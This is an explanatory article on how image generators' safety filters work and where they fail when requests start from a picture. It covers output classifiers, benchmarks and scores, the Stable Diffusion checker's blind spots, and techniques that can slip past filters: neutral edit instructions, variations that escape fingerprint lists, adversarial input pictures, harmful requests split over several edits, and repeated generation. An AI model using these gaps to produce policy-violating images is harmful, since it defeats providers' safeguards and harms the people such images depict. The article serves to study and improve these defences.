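# How image variation, captioning round trips and blending get generated images past safety filters

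## How image generators are guarded, and the three routes that start from a picture

An image generator is a model that produces a picture from text, one or more existing pictures, or both. Companies that offer one to the public publish a content policy on what it may not make, such as graphic violence or sexual images of real people, and enforce the policy with filters around the model. Some filters check the user's text, others check uploaded pictures, and others check the finished image. A violating image is one that breaks the policy, whether or not any filter catches it.

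Many of these safeguards date from when users requested pictures in words, which gave a filter most of the information about the picture they wanted. When a request starts from a picture, that picture carries the content, and the words can be as brief as "make it brighter". In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a study of four image editing systems, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that providers designed their safeguards mainly around text and that these largely overlook the picture. How far this is true varies a good deal by company and kind of content.

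### A text request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a watercolour of a lighthouse at dusk. OpenAI's products make a convenient example because the company publishes fairly detailed accounts of its safeguards, called system cards.

The request first meets the prompt filter, a classifier or language model that reads the text before any image is generated. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator from October 2023, the filter combined a general moderation classifier with blocklists, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that checks each request against the company's policy. Word lists were weak against what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words for something that looks like the prohibited thing. Testers found that an early DALL·E 3 would respond to such words,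 which OpenAI took as a reason not to rely on input filters alone.

The model itself can also refuse a request. A chat assistant often rewrites what the user typed before it reaches the image generator. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the prompts that DALL·E 3 received, and it could decline to write one. It could also change the request, for instance by removing a public figure's name. Newer models do something similar. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says the company trained the version that reasons before it draws to turn a bad request into a safe one. The user may therefore get a tamer picture instead of a visible refusal.

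The next stage is generation, where the training data matters because a model trained on little explicit material is less able to produce it. OpenAI removed the most explicit images from DALL·E 3's training data but loosened some of the broad filters it had used for DALL·E 2. Those filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

The last layer is the output classifier, a model that checks the finished image before the user sees it. It is the only layer that examines what the generator made, so it is especially important when the words are no longer informative. The lighthouse passes through every layer without anyone noticing.

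Yang and colleagues use "system" to mean the whole deployed pipeline, including the model, its filters and the interface code around them. One of their comparisons shows why it is useful to distinguish the system from the model. Alibaba offers its Qwen image editor both as a model that people can run on their own machines and as an online service based on that model. Given the same 5,940 pairs of picture and instruction, the local model refused none, while the online service blocked 6.8% by returning a persistent error message. The researchers could not see how the service's filtering works, but the little blocking it did came from the filters or interface code around the model.

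### What an upload adds, and what goes missing

When the user uploads a photograph of the lighthouse and types "make it evening", the system adds another layer, the input-image check, which screens the picture before the generator can use it. In OpenAI's version, a monitor examines all text and images going into the generator and stops the process if any of them violates the policy.

An editing instruction such as "Make it evening" doesn't describe the wanted picture. It could apply to any outdoor photograph, so nothing in it would trigger a filter that reads only the prompt. For their test of this property, Yang and colleagues applied the same neutral instructions, such as a request to improve the quality, to safe and unsafe pictures, so that any difference in how a system responded had to come from the picture.

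A photograph holds far more information than a sentence, but a classifier has to extract it, and even a perfect classification of the uploaded picture doesn't settle whether the edited image will break the policy, which is mainly about the output. An edit can turn an innocent photograph into a violating image, or make a violent photograph less harmful by blurring the injured person. Yang and colleagues count it as a mistake when a system blocks a request for that kind of blurring. A filter therefore has to consider the picture and the instruction together. OpenAI's system card of September 2026 lists a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompts, meant to find malicious edits, as a separate step. The overview in the April 2026 card doesn't include it.

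### The three routes

All of them use two pieces of technology. One is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of an image or text, so that similar contents lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but in a simplified example with two, the lighthouse photograph might have the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the phrase "a lighthouse at dusk" (0.8, 0.3), and a scanned tax form (0.1, 0.9). Closeness is often measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as vectors. This is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The photograph and the phrase score 0.97, while the photograph and the tax form score 0.22. A generator can take an embedding as its instruction instead of a sentence. A filter can also use an embedding to judge content. For example, the classifier that OpenAI built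 to catch racy output from DALL·E 3 consisted of an existing image encoder, CLIP, with a small scoring model on top.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can be used to caption a photograph or to check whether the photograph breaks a rule, so the same kind of model can serve as a filter or as part of the system that needs filtering.

The simplest way to start from a picture is image variation, which generates a new image that keeps the content or style of an existing one. For example, someone uploads a photograph of a red bicycle against a brick wall and gets back other red bicycles against other brick walls. In an edit, the user adds an instruction, such as to keep the bicycle but replace the wall with a hedge. A variation may involve no words, in which case the prompt filter has nothing to check and only the two checks that look at images apply.

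In a caption round trip, a vision-language model describes the bicycle photograph, and a generator makes a new picture from the description. Here the prompt filter does get a full text, but a model wrote it, in an even tone. The generator never receives the photograph, so a check on its image inputs has no image to examine. Chat assistants began passing prompts written by GPT-4 to DALL·E 3 in 2023, and an assistant that can also view pictures can do the whole round trip.

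Blending means generating one image from two or more source images, for instance by combining the bicycle from one photograph with the blue-and-white pattern of a Delft tile from another. A reference image is a picture supplied to steer the subject, style or layout. An input-image check that examines each source separately can correctly pass them all and still miss a harmful combination, because the combined image does not exist until the generator makes it.

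### From research preview to everyday function

Commercial image generators have let users start from a picture almost since they first appeared. OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 to a small group in April 2022 and opened a beta that July. The product offered variations and accepted uploads, and from early on it filtered both text and image inputs. OpenAI promised on its *DALL·E 2* page not to generate images if its filters found that text prompts or image uploads might violate its policies. More now depends on the check on input images than it did then.

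In 2023, DALL·E 3 turned text into images, with the chat model as go-between, according to its system card. Images became a main form of input again in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation directly into GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety addendum (2025) lists image-to-image work first among the new capabilities that bring new risks. By December 2025, every ChatGPT user could edit photos as well as create images from scratch, according to *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025).

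OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises the September 2026 release mainly for its fidelity to the source. The model is said to keep the subjects of reference photographs recognisable in new settings and styles, and to preserve earlier changes over a long series of edits. These features are useful to customers, but they also make anything in the uploaded picture, including anything harmful, more likely to survive into the finished one.

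The same announcement reports more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the API, which other companies use to build on the models. The Next Web points out that this is the company's own number and that nobody has independently audited it. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, raises it to 4 billion. ChatGPT alone accounts for 1.5 billion a week, according to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*, an interview with the product lead for ChatGPT's consumer side, though the figures may not describe the same week. None of these totals shows how many requests start from a picture rather than from text.

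For comparison, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had generated just over 3 million images in total since the preview began a month earlier. At 3 billion images a week, a failure that affects one in a million happens 3,000 times a week.

### Counting failures, and telling them apart

Published evaluations use a few measures that are less consistent than their names suggest. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to obtain a violating image. The generator produces a violating image in 200 cases and something harmless in the other 800, and the output classifier catches 180 of the 200 violating images. Recall, the share of violating images that a filter catches, is 90%, and 20 violating images reach the testers.

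The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a study counts as having passed the safeguards. The rate here is 2% if only violating images shown on the screen count, and 82% if any returned picture counts. Real studies also differ in what they count. In its September 2026 evaluation, OpenAI reports violating images shown as a share of all test prompts. Yang and colleagues record a request as allowed whenever an edited picture comes back, and they warn that the picture may be safe. Comparing such percentages without checking the definitions is therefore meaningless.

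Over-refusal is the blocking of harmless requests. Testers have to measure it alongside recall, on a separate set of harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Flags are often wrong. Jang reported that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the DALL·E 2 images that OpenAI had flagged as possible violations by May 2022.

An objectionable picture can get out because the filter failed, which is the usual complaint, but the generator also had to produce the picture when prompted. Sometimes the policy permits the picture, and no filter was supposed to stop it.

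Compliance by the model and misses by the filter can move in opposite directions. In its tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI first counted how many generated images broke the policy and then how many of those the filters would have missed. The version that reasons before it draws made far fewer violating images than the standard version, 6.7% of its output against 22.0%. The filters missed a larger share of the ones it did make. Yet about 99% of outcomes were safe in both cases. Somebody who looked only at recall would have picked the standard version as the better guarded of the two, and somebody who looked only at the model would have picked the other. (OpenAI wrote the test prompts to provoke violations, so neither rate describes ordinary use.)

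It is harder to infer from a test what a policy permits, because testers bring their own idea of what is unsafe. Yang and colleagues used pictures from an existing dataset that labels them safe or unsafe. OpenAI's system allowed 70.4% of the edits to unsafe political pictures, while Google's allowed 34.8%. Different rules may explain part of that gap, since the researchers found that the platforms' policies focus less on political content than on hate, violence or sex. But all the platforms they surveyed prohibit unsafe sexual images, and the commercial services still allowed between 14.8% and 38.1% of the edits to such pictures, including requests to obscure the sensitive part. If the rules do permit a picture, blocking it requires changing the policy rather than improving the classifier.

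## How a classifier judges a finished image, and what it misses

Most output classifiers that researchers have tested examine only the finished image, so they work the same way whether the user typed a paragraph, uploaded a photograph or blended two. How well they recognise a violation depends a lot on how their developers defined one, which can be through a stored list of concepts, a large set of labelled examples or a written policy.

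### A stored list of concepts

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run, came out in August 2022 with a safety checker that its developers had added three days earlier. They published the checker's code without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did.

It starts by passing the finished picture through CLIP, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers. CLIP's developers trained it to place pictures close to their captions, so the embedding of a phrase can stand in for pictures of whatever the phrase names. The checker stores 17 of these phrase embeddings. It takes the cosine between the picture and each of them, and blacks out the picture if any cosine is above the threshold for that concept. Write e(x) for the embedding of picture x, cᵢ for a stored concept and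 tᵢ for its threshold. The checker flags the picture when

e(x) · cᵢ / (‖e(x)‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > tᵢ for at least one i from 1 to 17.

The thresholds were between 0.18 and 0.22. They are this low because CLIP gives a real picture and a phrase that fits it a much smaller cosine than the lighthouse had in the earlier two-number example. Suppose the list held only "bicycle", with a threshold of 0.20, and "tram", with a threshold of 0.21. A street photograph that scored 0.23 for "bicycle" and 0.15 for "tram" would fail because its bicycle score is above the threshold. A photograph of horses would pass because nothing on the list is about horses.

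The checker used three further embeddings, all for depictions of children, to adjust the thresholds for the other 17. If a picture was close to any of the three, the checker lowered those thresholds, which made it stricter.

The developers had stored the concepts only as numbers because, they later told the researchers, they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through CLIP, looked for matches, and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, with close guesses for the other two. Every one concerned nudity or sex, so the checker ignored violence and gore. This included violence against children, because the stricter thresholds for pictures of children applied only to sexual concepts. This was a gap in the policy the checker enforced rather than a mistake in recognising pictures, and anyone building on the model in 2022 had no documentation of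 it.

Adding violence to the list would have closed that gap, but some of the other problems are inherent in the method. CLIP learned unintended associations from its training pictures and captions. The checker blocked 8 of 15 generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers asked for Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. It also blocked some abstract pictures. The embedding summarises the whole picture, so a small detail counts for less than the main subject. A bare concept also can't include an exception, such as one for medical teaching.

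### One trained output for each category

Instead of naming a concept, developers can show the classifier examples. They collect pictures, have people label them, and fit a small scoring layer for each category on top of an image encoder such as CLIP. The layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

scoreₖ(x) = σ(wₖ · e(x) + bₖ)

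Here wₖ holds the weights for category k, bₖ is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each picture gets a separate score for each category, such as violence or sexual content. OpenAI's classifier for racy DALL·E 3 output had roughly this structure with a single output. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, trained a version with eleven outputs.

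Labelled examples can teach the classifier distinctions that are hard to put in a phrase. If the training set has plenty of swimmers marked as harmless, the classifier can learn not to flag them. But it has no output for a category that its developers left out. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran several narrow classifiers on six sets of pictures, each covering one kind of unsafe content. One weapon detector was right on 74% of the weapon pictures and scored zero on the self-harm, sexual, smoking and violence sets. Those zeros are expected of a weapon detector, but a provider that builds its output check from such classifiers has to know which categories none of them covers.

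A classifier can learn some context, such as that a syringe in a hospital is harmless, if its training pictures include hospitals. But it can't apply a new written rule from the provider until the developers relabel pictures and retrain it, because it takes only images as input.

### Where to put the threshold

Both designs produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which an image is blocked. Suppose a provider bans pictures of clowns. Its classifier gives five clown pictures scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35. The lowest-scoring picture shows a clown in plain clothes, seen from behind. Ten permitted pictures score 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The highest-scoring of these shows a football supporter in face paint.

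| Threshold | Clown pictures caught | Clown pictures missed | Permitted pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 raises recall from 40% to 100%, but also blocks the football supporter and three other permitted pictures. No threshold blocks every clown and allows every permitted picture, because the supporter scores higher than three of the clowns. Only a classifier that separates the two groups better can reduce both kinds of error at once.

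Studies often combine the two errors in one number, the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really break the policy, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as a percentage. In the clown example, it is 73 at a threshold of 0.5 and 71 at 0.3. The two thresholds score almost the same, although 0.5 misses a clown and 0.3 blocks twice as many permitted pictures. A provider that cares much more about one kind of error than the other shouldn't use F1 to choose a threshold.

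### A model that reads the policy

The newest of the three designs gives a vision-language model a written policy. Meta's guard model, described in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), is a fairly typical example. It receives numbered descriptions of the unsafe categories, the conversation with its image, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated.

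*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) checks images against a policy with nine categories, each listing what an image should not show and what it can show. It returns a rating, the best-fitting category and a written reason. A provider can change the policy by moving an item from one list to the other or by allowing a whole category. To train the guard on such changes, the researchers took images rated unsafe, declared the violated category permitted, and changed the correct answer to safe.

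With a guard like this, the provider in the clown example could write "no clowns, except in advertisements for a circus" and need no new training pictures. The wording affects performance. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, only to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, its F1 score was 61. Adding the definitions raised the score to 68, and also telling the model to set aside its own idea of what is unsafe raised it to 71.

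A model that can describe the parts of a picture also has some chance with meaning that arises only from their combination. Picture a tortoise wearing the logo of a parcel company. The tortoise is harmless and so is the logo, but together they insult the company. A concept list would need an entry for that exact joke, and a trained classifier would need examples of similar ones. A vision-language guard could in principle work it out. How often guards manage this with real violations is unclear, since UnsafeBench has no separate score for such pictures. (Messages hidden in ordinary scenes are harder again, because the model may not notice the second element.)

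Researchers can more easily test whether guards follow the policy they are given. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 265 pictures and wrote 2,000 test cases in which the same picture breaks one policy and complies with another. For example, a nude in a medical textbook might be acceptable on an education site but not in a family app. Their main measure credits a guard only when it gets both cases in a pair right. A guard that ignored the policy would score 0, and one that answered at random would score about 25.

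Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6. Among the general models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, GPT-5.4 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6. Many of the guards could recognise risky content to some extent but, like the older classifiers, gave much the same answer whatever the policy permitted.

The researchers' own guard, which they trained on matched pairs of this kind, scored 72.1. Its plain accuracy was 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on but only 70% on policies held out from training, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 78%. People who did the same task were right 89% of the time.

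Classifiers have similar trouble with small differences within a picture. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used an image editor to make safe copies of unsafe pictures, changing only the offending part. A weapon might become a camera while the person, the room and the light stay the same. They had people label the pictures under five policies, from one that permits almost everything to one that forbids a kiss. When Song and colleagues ran guards on this test, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 30 and their own guard scored 62, both poor results for a kind of picture that image editors produce all the time.

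### Photographs and generated pictures

Developers trained many image classifiers on pictures from the web and then used them on generated ones. UnsafeBench measures how well that works. To build it, Qu and colleagues took eleven categories from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL·E and used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a huge index of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures, most of them from Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the results. After they dropped the unclear cases, 10,146 pictures remained, about 40% of them unsafe.

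They tested eight classifiers across all three designs. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for one classifier of each design, first on web pictures and then on generated ones. MultiHeaded has one trained output for each category it covers, and its developers trained it only on generated pictures. A dash means the classifier doesn't cover that category.

| Category | Stable Diffusion checker | MultiHeaded | GPT-4V |
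|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 83.3 / 72.7 | 69.2 / 81.5 | 86.6 / 82.7 |
| Shocking | – | 64.4 / 78.0 | 72.4 / 87.5 |
| Violence | – | 24.7 / 53.3 | 77.4 / 71.2 |
| Political | – | 20.9 / 74.4 | 60.5 / 90.9 |
| Hate | – | 32.0 / 22.5 | 55.6 / 25.4 |
| Harassment | – | – | 70.6 / 63.5 |
| Self-harm | – | – | 55.7 / 61.3 |
| Illegal activity | – | – | 89.7 / 70.1 |
| Deception | – | – | 82.7 / 42.2 |
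| Health | – | – | 40.5 / 62.1 |
| Spam | – | – | 71.8 / 17.1 |

GPT-4V's overall F1 score was nearly the same for web pictures (71.2) and generated ones (70.7). But on generated pictures it scored 30 points lower for hate, 40 lower for deception, and 30 higher for political pictures. Some of these differences may come from the mix of pictures, because F1 also depends on how many of the test pictures are unsafe. MultiHeaded did better on generated pictures in four of its five categories, as expected from its training.

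The researchers found that many of the generated pictures the classifiers misjudged looked like paintings or drawings, and many were grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused errors, they took unsafe photographs that three classifiers had judged correctly and made versions that looked increasingly like paintings, and others arranged in grids. As the painted look became stronger or the grid finer, the classifiers generally got fewer right. The test used only 17 originals and 153 altered versions, but it bears directly on image variation, which can change a picture's style while keeping its content. Qu and colleagues judged the content regardless of style, though whether a painting of something prohibited is itself prohibited is partly a policy question.

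Q16 and GPT-4V make different errors in the hate category, which their F1 scores don't show. Q16, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two learned reference points, missed 31% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Q16 has the better F1, 53 against 42, but a provider worried mainly about hateful pictures getting out would still prefer GPT-4V, even though it would flag many more of its users' harmless pictures. Both classifiers missed 58 of the hateful pictures, some of which showed swastika tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature. Recognising these requires specific knowledge of the symbols as well as the ability to make them out in the picture.

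The designs also differed in how well they withstood deliberate interference. Random noise barely affected any classifier. The researchers then used each classifier's own internals to calculate changes to the pictures that people can hardly notice. Under the strongest method, the five older classifiers were still right on fewer than 1% of the pictures they had previously judged correctly, while LLaVA, an open vision-language model, was still right on 71% of the web pictures and 59% of the generated ones. The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4V because its internals aren't public.

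### Newer guards and the test sets they come with

Developers have released many specialised guards since UnsafeBench appeared, but progress on that benchmark has been uneven. Piao and colleagues report an overall F1 of 47 for Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 72 for their own guard, which scores 89 on sexual content but only 51 on hate. Song and colleagues report 64 for their guard and 7 for Llama Guard 4. GPT-4V scored 71 in 2024. The studies don't all use the same categories and images, so gaps of a few points mean little, but specialised guards from 2026 clearly don't always outperform a general model from 2024.

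Developers usually report much higher figures on test sets they built themselves. SafeVision, a guard from Xu and colleagues, was right on 91.3% of the pictures in its developers' harder test set, 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench it was right on 71.4%, and its lead shrank to 1.1 points. These accuracies aren't comparable with the F1 scores above. A guard trained by Qu and colleagues similarly beat GPT-4V by 13 points of F1 on UnsafeBench pictures held back from training, but by less than one point on average across five outside datasets. The score of their classifier with eleven trained outputs fell from 86 to 75 on the outside datasets.

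Helff and colleagues report that their larger LlavaGuard model caught 91% of the unsafe pictures in their own test set, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues compared seven image checkers on about 11,400 generated pictures that people had labelled.

| Checker | Recall | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% |
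| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

LlavaGuard and GPT-4o rank in opposite orders in the two studies. Both results could be right, because the studies used different pictures and different definitions of unsafe. A guard's recall therefore depends on the test set, and a provider can't assume it will be the same on its own users' pictures.

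The two commercial services at the bottom of the table block hardly any harmless images, which suggests a high threshold. That may partly explain Azure's low ranking, but it can't explain that of OpenAI's tool. Jin and colleagues also calculated how often each checker scores a violating image higher than a harmless one, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. OpenAI's tool scored 50%, no better than chance. However, the benchmark's prompts included disinformation and copyright infringement, which a general moderation tool may not have been meant to catch. The result also covers only this tool, not the whole stack of filters around OpenAI's image products.

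Even with GPT-4o's error rates, a filter would mostly block harmless pictures at realistic proportions. Nearly half of the pictures in this test were violating. If only one in 1,000 were, then out of a million pictures the filter would catch 864 of the 1,000 violating ones and block about 29,000 harmless ones, so roughly 97% of its blocks would be mistakes. The provider could raise the threshold to block fewer harmless pictures, but the filter would then miss more than the 136 violating ones it already misses.

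Price and speed limit which classifiers providers can use. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes to classify 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V. At that price, checking the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reports would cost $60 million a week. Prices have changed since 2024, and smaller guards are much faster. SafeVision takes 0.07 seconds per picture for a label alone and 0.3 seconds with an explanation, compared with 5 seconds for GPT-4o in the same tests. Letting a model reason at length takes more time and doesn't always help. In Song and colleagues' tests, it raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 19 to 30 on pairs of policies, but the time per picture rose from 0.1 to 13 seconds. Their own small guard did better when they trained it to give only the verdict.

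## Image variation and editing

The three main ways to make a new image from an old one are to regenerate it from an embedding, to add noise and remove it again, and to ask a model for a particular change. They differ in how much of the old image they keep, and so in what an output classifier has to detect in the new one. The example throughout is a photograph of a red bicycle against a brick wall.

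### Regenerating from an embedding

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, described unCLIP, the design behind DALL·E 2. It has two parts. The prior turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding, and the decoder turns that embedding into a picture. For a caption y, a picture x and the picture's embedding z,

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

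where P(z | y) is the prior and P(x | z, y) is the decoder. To make a variation, the system skips the prior. It runs the bicycle photograph through CLIP and gives the resulting embedding straight to the decoder, so nobody has to write a caption.

The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture is left. The noise is different each time, so one embedding can produce any number of pictures. They share the features captured in the embedding and differ in the details missing from it. In the researchers' examples, variations of a painting kept its clock and surrealist style, and variations of a logo kept the overlapping strokes and colour gradients. Details such as shape and orientation changed.

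The embedding is poor at recording which property belongs to which object. When the source showed objects of different colours, the decoder often mixed the colours up. If the brick wall had a blue door, some variations might show a blue bicycle next to a red door. The embedding also records spelling poorly, so the text on a shop sign would probably be garbled. These errors can remove a policy violation that was in the source or introduce a new one, because a violation may depend on who is doing what to whom, or on a few written words.

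An embedding can also contain information that a classifier misses. Ramesh and colleagues used a picture of an apple that CLIP misclassified as an iPod, giving the correct label a probability of 0.02%. The decoder still generated apples from the same embedding, never iPods. A filter that compares embeddings with stored phrases, like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, could therefore pass a picture whose embedding contains enough for the generator to reproduce the prohibited content.

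According to the *Deprecation Reminder*, OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 2 to shut down in May 2026. Newer image editors still use embeddings, but usually alongside a more detailed record of the source image.

### Adding noise and removing it

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, worked from the pixels of the source instead. Their method adds random noise to the picture and has a diffusion model remove it. Normally such a model starts from pure noise. Here it starts partway through the process, from a noisy picture in which some of the original is still present:

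x(t) = α(t) x(0) + σ(t) z

The source picture is x(0), and z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution for each pixel value. The time t runs from 0, the untouched picture, to 1, when it is practically all noise. α(t) sets how much of the source remains, and σ(t) sets how much noise is added. In one form of the method, α stays at 1 and the noise grows until it hides the picture. In the other, α² + σ² = 1, so the source fades as the noise grows.

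In the fading form with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, a pixel value of 0.5 with a noise draw of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, which is too noisy to guess the original value from. But over a patch of 10,000 pixels, the noise mostly cancels out and typically shifts the average by only about 0.006. The position of the wall and the large areas of colour therefore survive, while the spokes and mortar lines disappear and the model has to generate new ones.

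Adding more noise makes the result look more realistic but resemble the source less. Meng and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between the two images, and this limit grows with the noise level. Part of the distance comes from the random noise and part from the changes the model makes while removing it.

Their model took no text, and one of its main uses was to turn crude strokes of colour into realistic pictures, for example of bedrooms. An input-image check can detect little in a few brown and white strokes, because most of the detail appears only in the finished picture.

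*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) reports experiments that added noise to images and then removed it, with results averaged over about 100,000 photographs. A little noise changed only the fine details. At an intermediate level, the class of the image (the kind of thing it shows) changed suddenly, although some small features of the original remained. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern and explains it with a model in which small features combine into larger ones, so a new subject can reuse pieces of the old one.

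So the bicycle would stay a bicycle up to some level of noise, and beyond that it might become a market stall with the same patch of red. If the source image breaks the rules, a variation made with less noise than this will usually still show the prohibited content. Once the noise exceeds that level, a similar colour or texture is only weak evidence that the prohibited subject is still there.

### Editing by instruction

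Current products mostly let the user say what to change. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) credits Brooks, Holynski and Efros (*InstructPix2Pix*, 2022) with the first model that learned to edit from instructions. They used the language model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion to create a large set of example edits, then trained their own model on these. It could edit real photographs in seconds without a full description of either the original or the result.

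Many newer editors encode the source image in two ways. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's editor does this. A vision-language model processes the image together with the user's instruction, which helps the editor follow it. A separate encoder, called a VAE, compresses the image into numbers that keep its fine visual detail, which helps preserve its appearance and structure.

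Other developers found that an editor needs to represent both an image's meaning and its pixel-level detail. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) reports that representations of meaning often lack that detail. The researchers tried two ways of adding the VAE's numbers and got the most consistent edits when they used both at once. In *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025), the editing score fell from 0.22 to 0.04 when the researchers removed the part of the training that preserves meaning.

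Editors don't have to use diffusion. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, meaning the model produces a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from the earlier ones. The result is much the same for the user. If the user asks for the wall to be replaced with a hedge, a good editor of either kind returns the same bicycle, with the same scratches on the frame, in front of a hedge.

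Developers are working to make edits more exact. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 is better at changing only what the user asked for, and Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that one version of Images 2.6 keeps characters and products more consistent from one edit to the next. Users can also mark where on the picture a change belongs, so the typed instruction can be even shorter. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists this feature for outside developers from November 2026.

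The table shows roughly what each method would do to the bicycle photograph.

| Method | Kept | Made anew |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Red bicycle, brick wall, general style | Layout, viewing angle, pattern of the bricks, lettering |
| Moderate noise | Layout, large areas of colour, usually the subject | Spokes, mortar lines and other fine detail |
| Instruction to replace the wall | The bicycle, down to small marks | The wall |

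### What the filters have left to work with

Besides giving a prompt filter nothing to object to, a neutral instruction can lower the score from a classifier that takes in both the words and the picture. Yang and colleagues ran their test pictures through OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and then did the same for each picture paired with an instruction. The averages were:

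| What the tool judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unsafe picture alone | 0.326 |
| Unsafe picture, neutral instruction | 0.195 |
| Unsafe picture, harmful instruction | 0.321 |
| Safe picture, harmful instruction | 0.113 |

The drop from 0.326 to 0.195 may partly reflect selection. The researchers chose the unsafe pictures for their high scores on this same tool, so any change to the input was likely to lower the average somewhat. Even so, a provider that sets its threshold using pictures alone may catch fewer unsafe ones when they come with an instruction.

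The tool still rated an unsafe picture with neutral words as riskier than a safe picture with harmful words. The editors from Google and OpenAI did the opposite, blocking under a quarter of requests with the unsafe picture and over 80% of those with the harmful words. Yang and colleagues count refusing to sharpen a violent photograph as correct, but acknowledge that this is debatable. A newspaper's picture desk, for example, would have good reasons to ask for that edit.

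Image variation can also weaken safeguards that rely on stored fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from an image, so that a company can recognise a known prohibited picture without classifying it again. The strictest kind changes completely if a single pixel changes. A perceptual fingerprint reflects the picture's coarse pattern, so it stays nearly the same when somebody resizes the file and would probably still match a slightly brightened copy. Neither kind reliably matches a new picture of the same subject. A variation made from the embedding of the bicycle photograph has a different layout, so its fingerprint would probably not match the original's, although anyone could tell that the two pictures show the same sort of scene.

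The list of fingerprints still matches the original image when somebody uploads it, but a new variation isn't on any list until a reviewer finds it and adds it. A company could compare embeddings instead, since a variation should lie close to its source. But many unrelated photographs of the same subject, such as a red bicycle, also lie close to the source, so the comparison can flag images for review but can't prove that one came from the other.

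All of this can happen with an ordinary upload and instruction, but some people also alter the input on purpose. *AdvI2I* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) shows that subtle changes to an input picture can make an editing model produce explicit images even when the text is harmless. Users can also spread a harmful request over several edits that each look acceptable, so a filter that judges every edit separately may miss their combined result.

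### How the chance of a miss grows with repetition

Users often generate several versions of a picture and keep the one they like. If the versions are violating, each is another chance for the output classifier to make a mistake. Suppose that the classifier has a recall of 90% and that its errors are independent, meaning that a miss on one image makes a miss on the next neither more nor less likely. It then catches all of n violating images with probability 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that at least one passes is

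1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that all ten images are blocked is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Recall | 1 violating image | 10 violating images | 50 violating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

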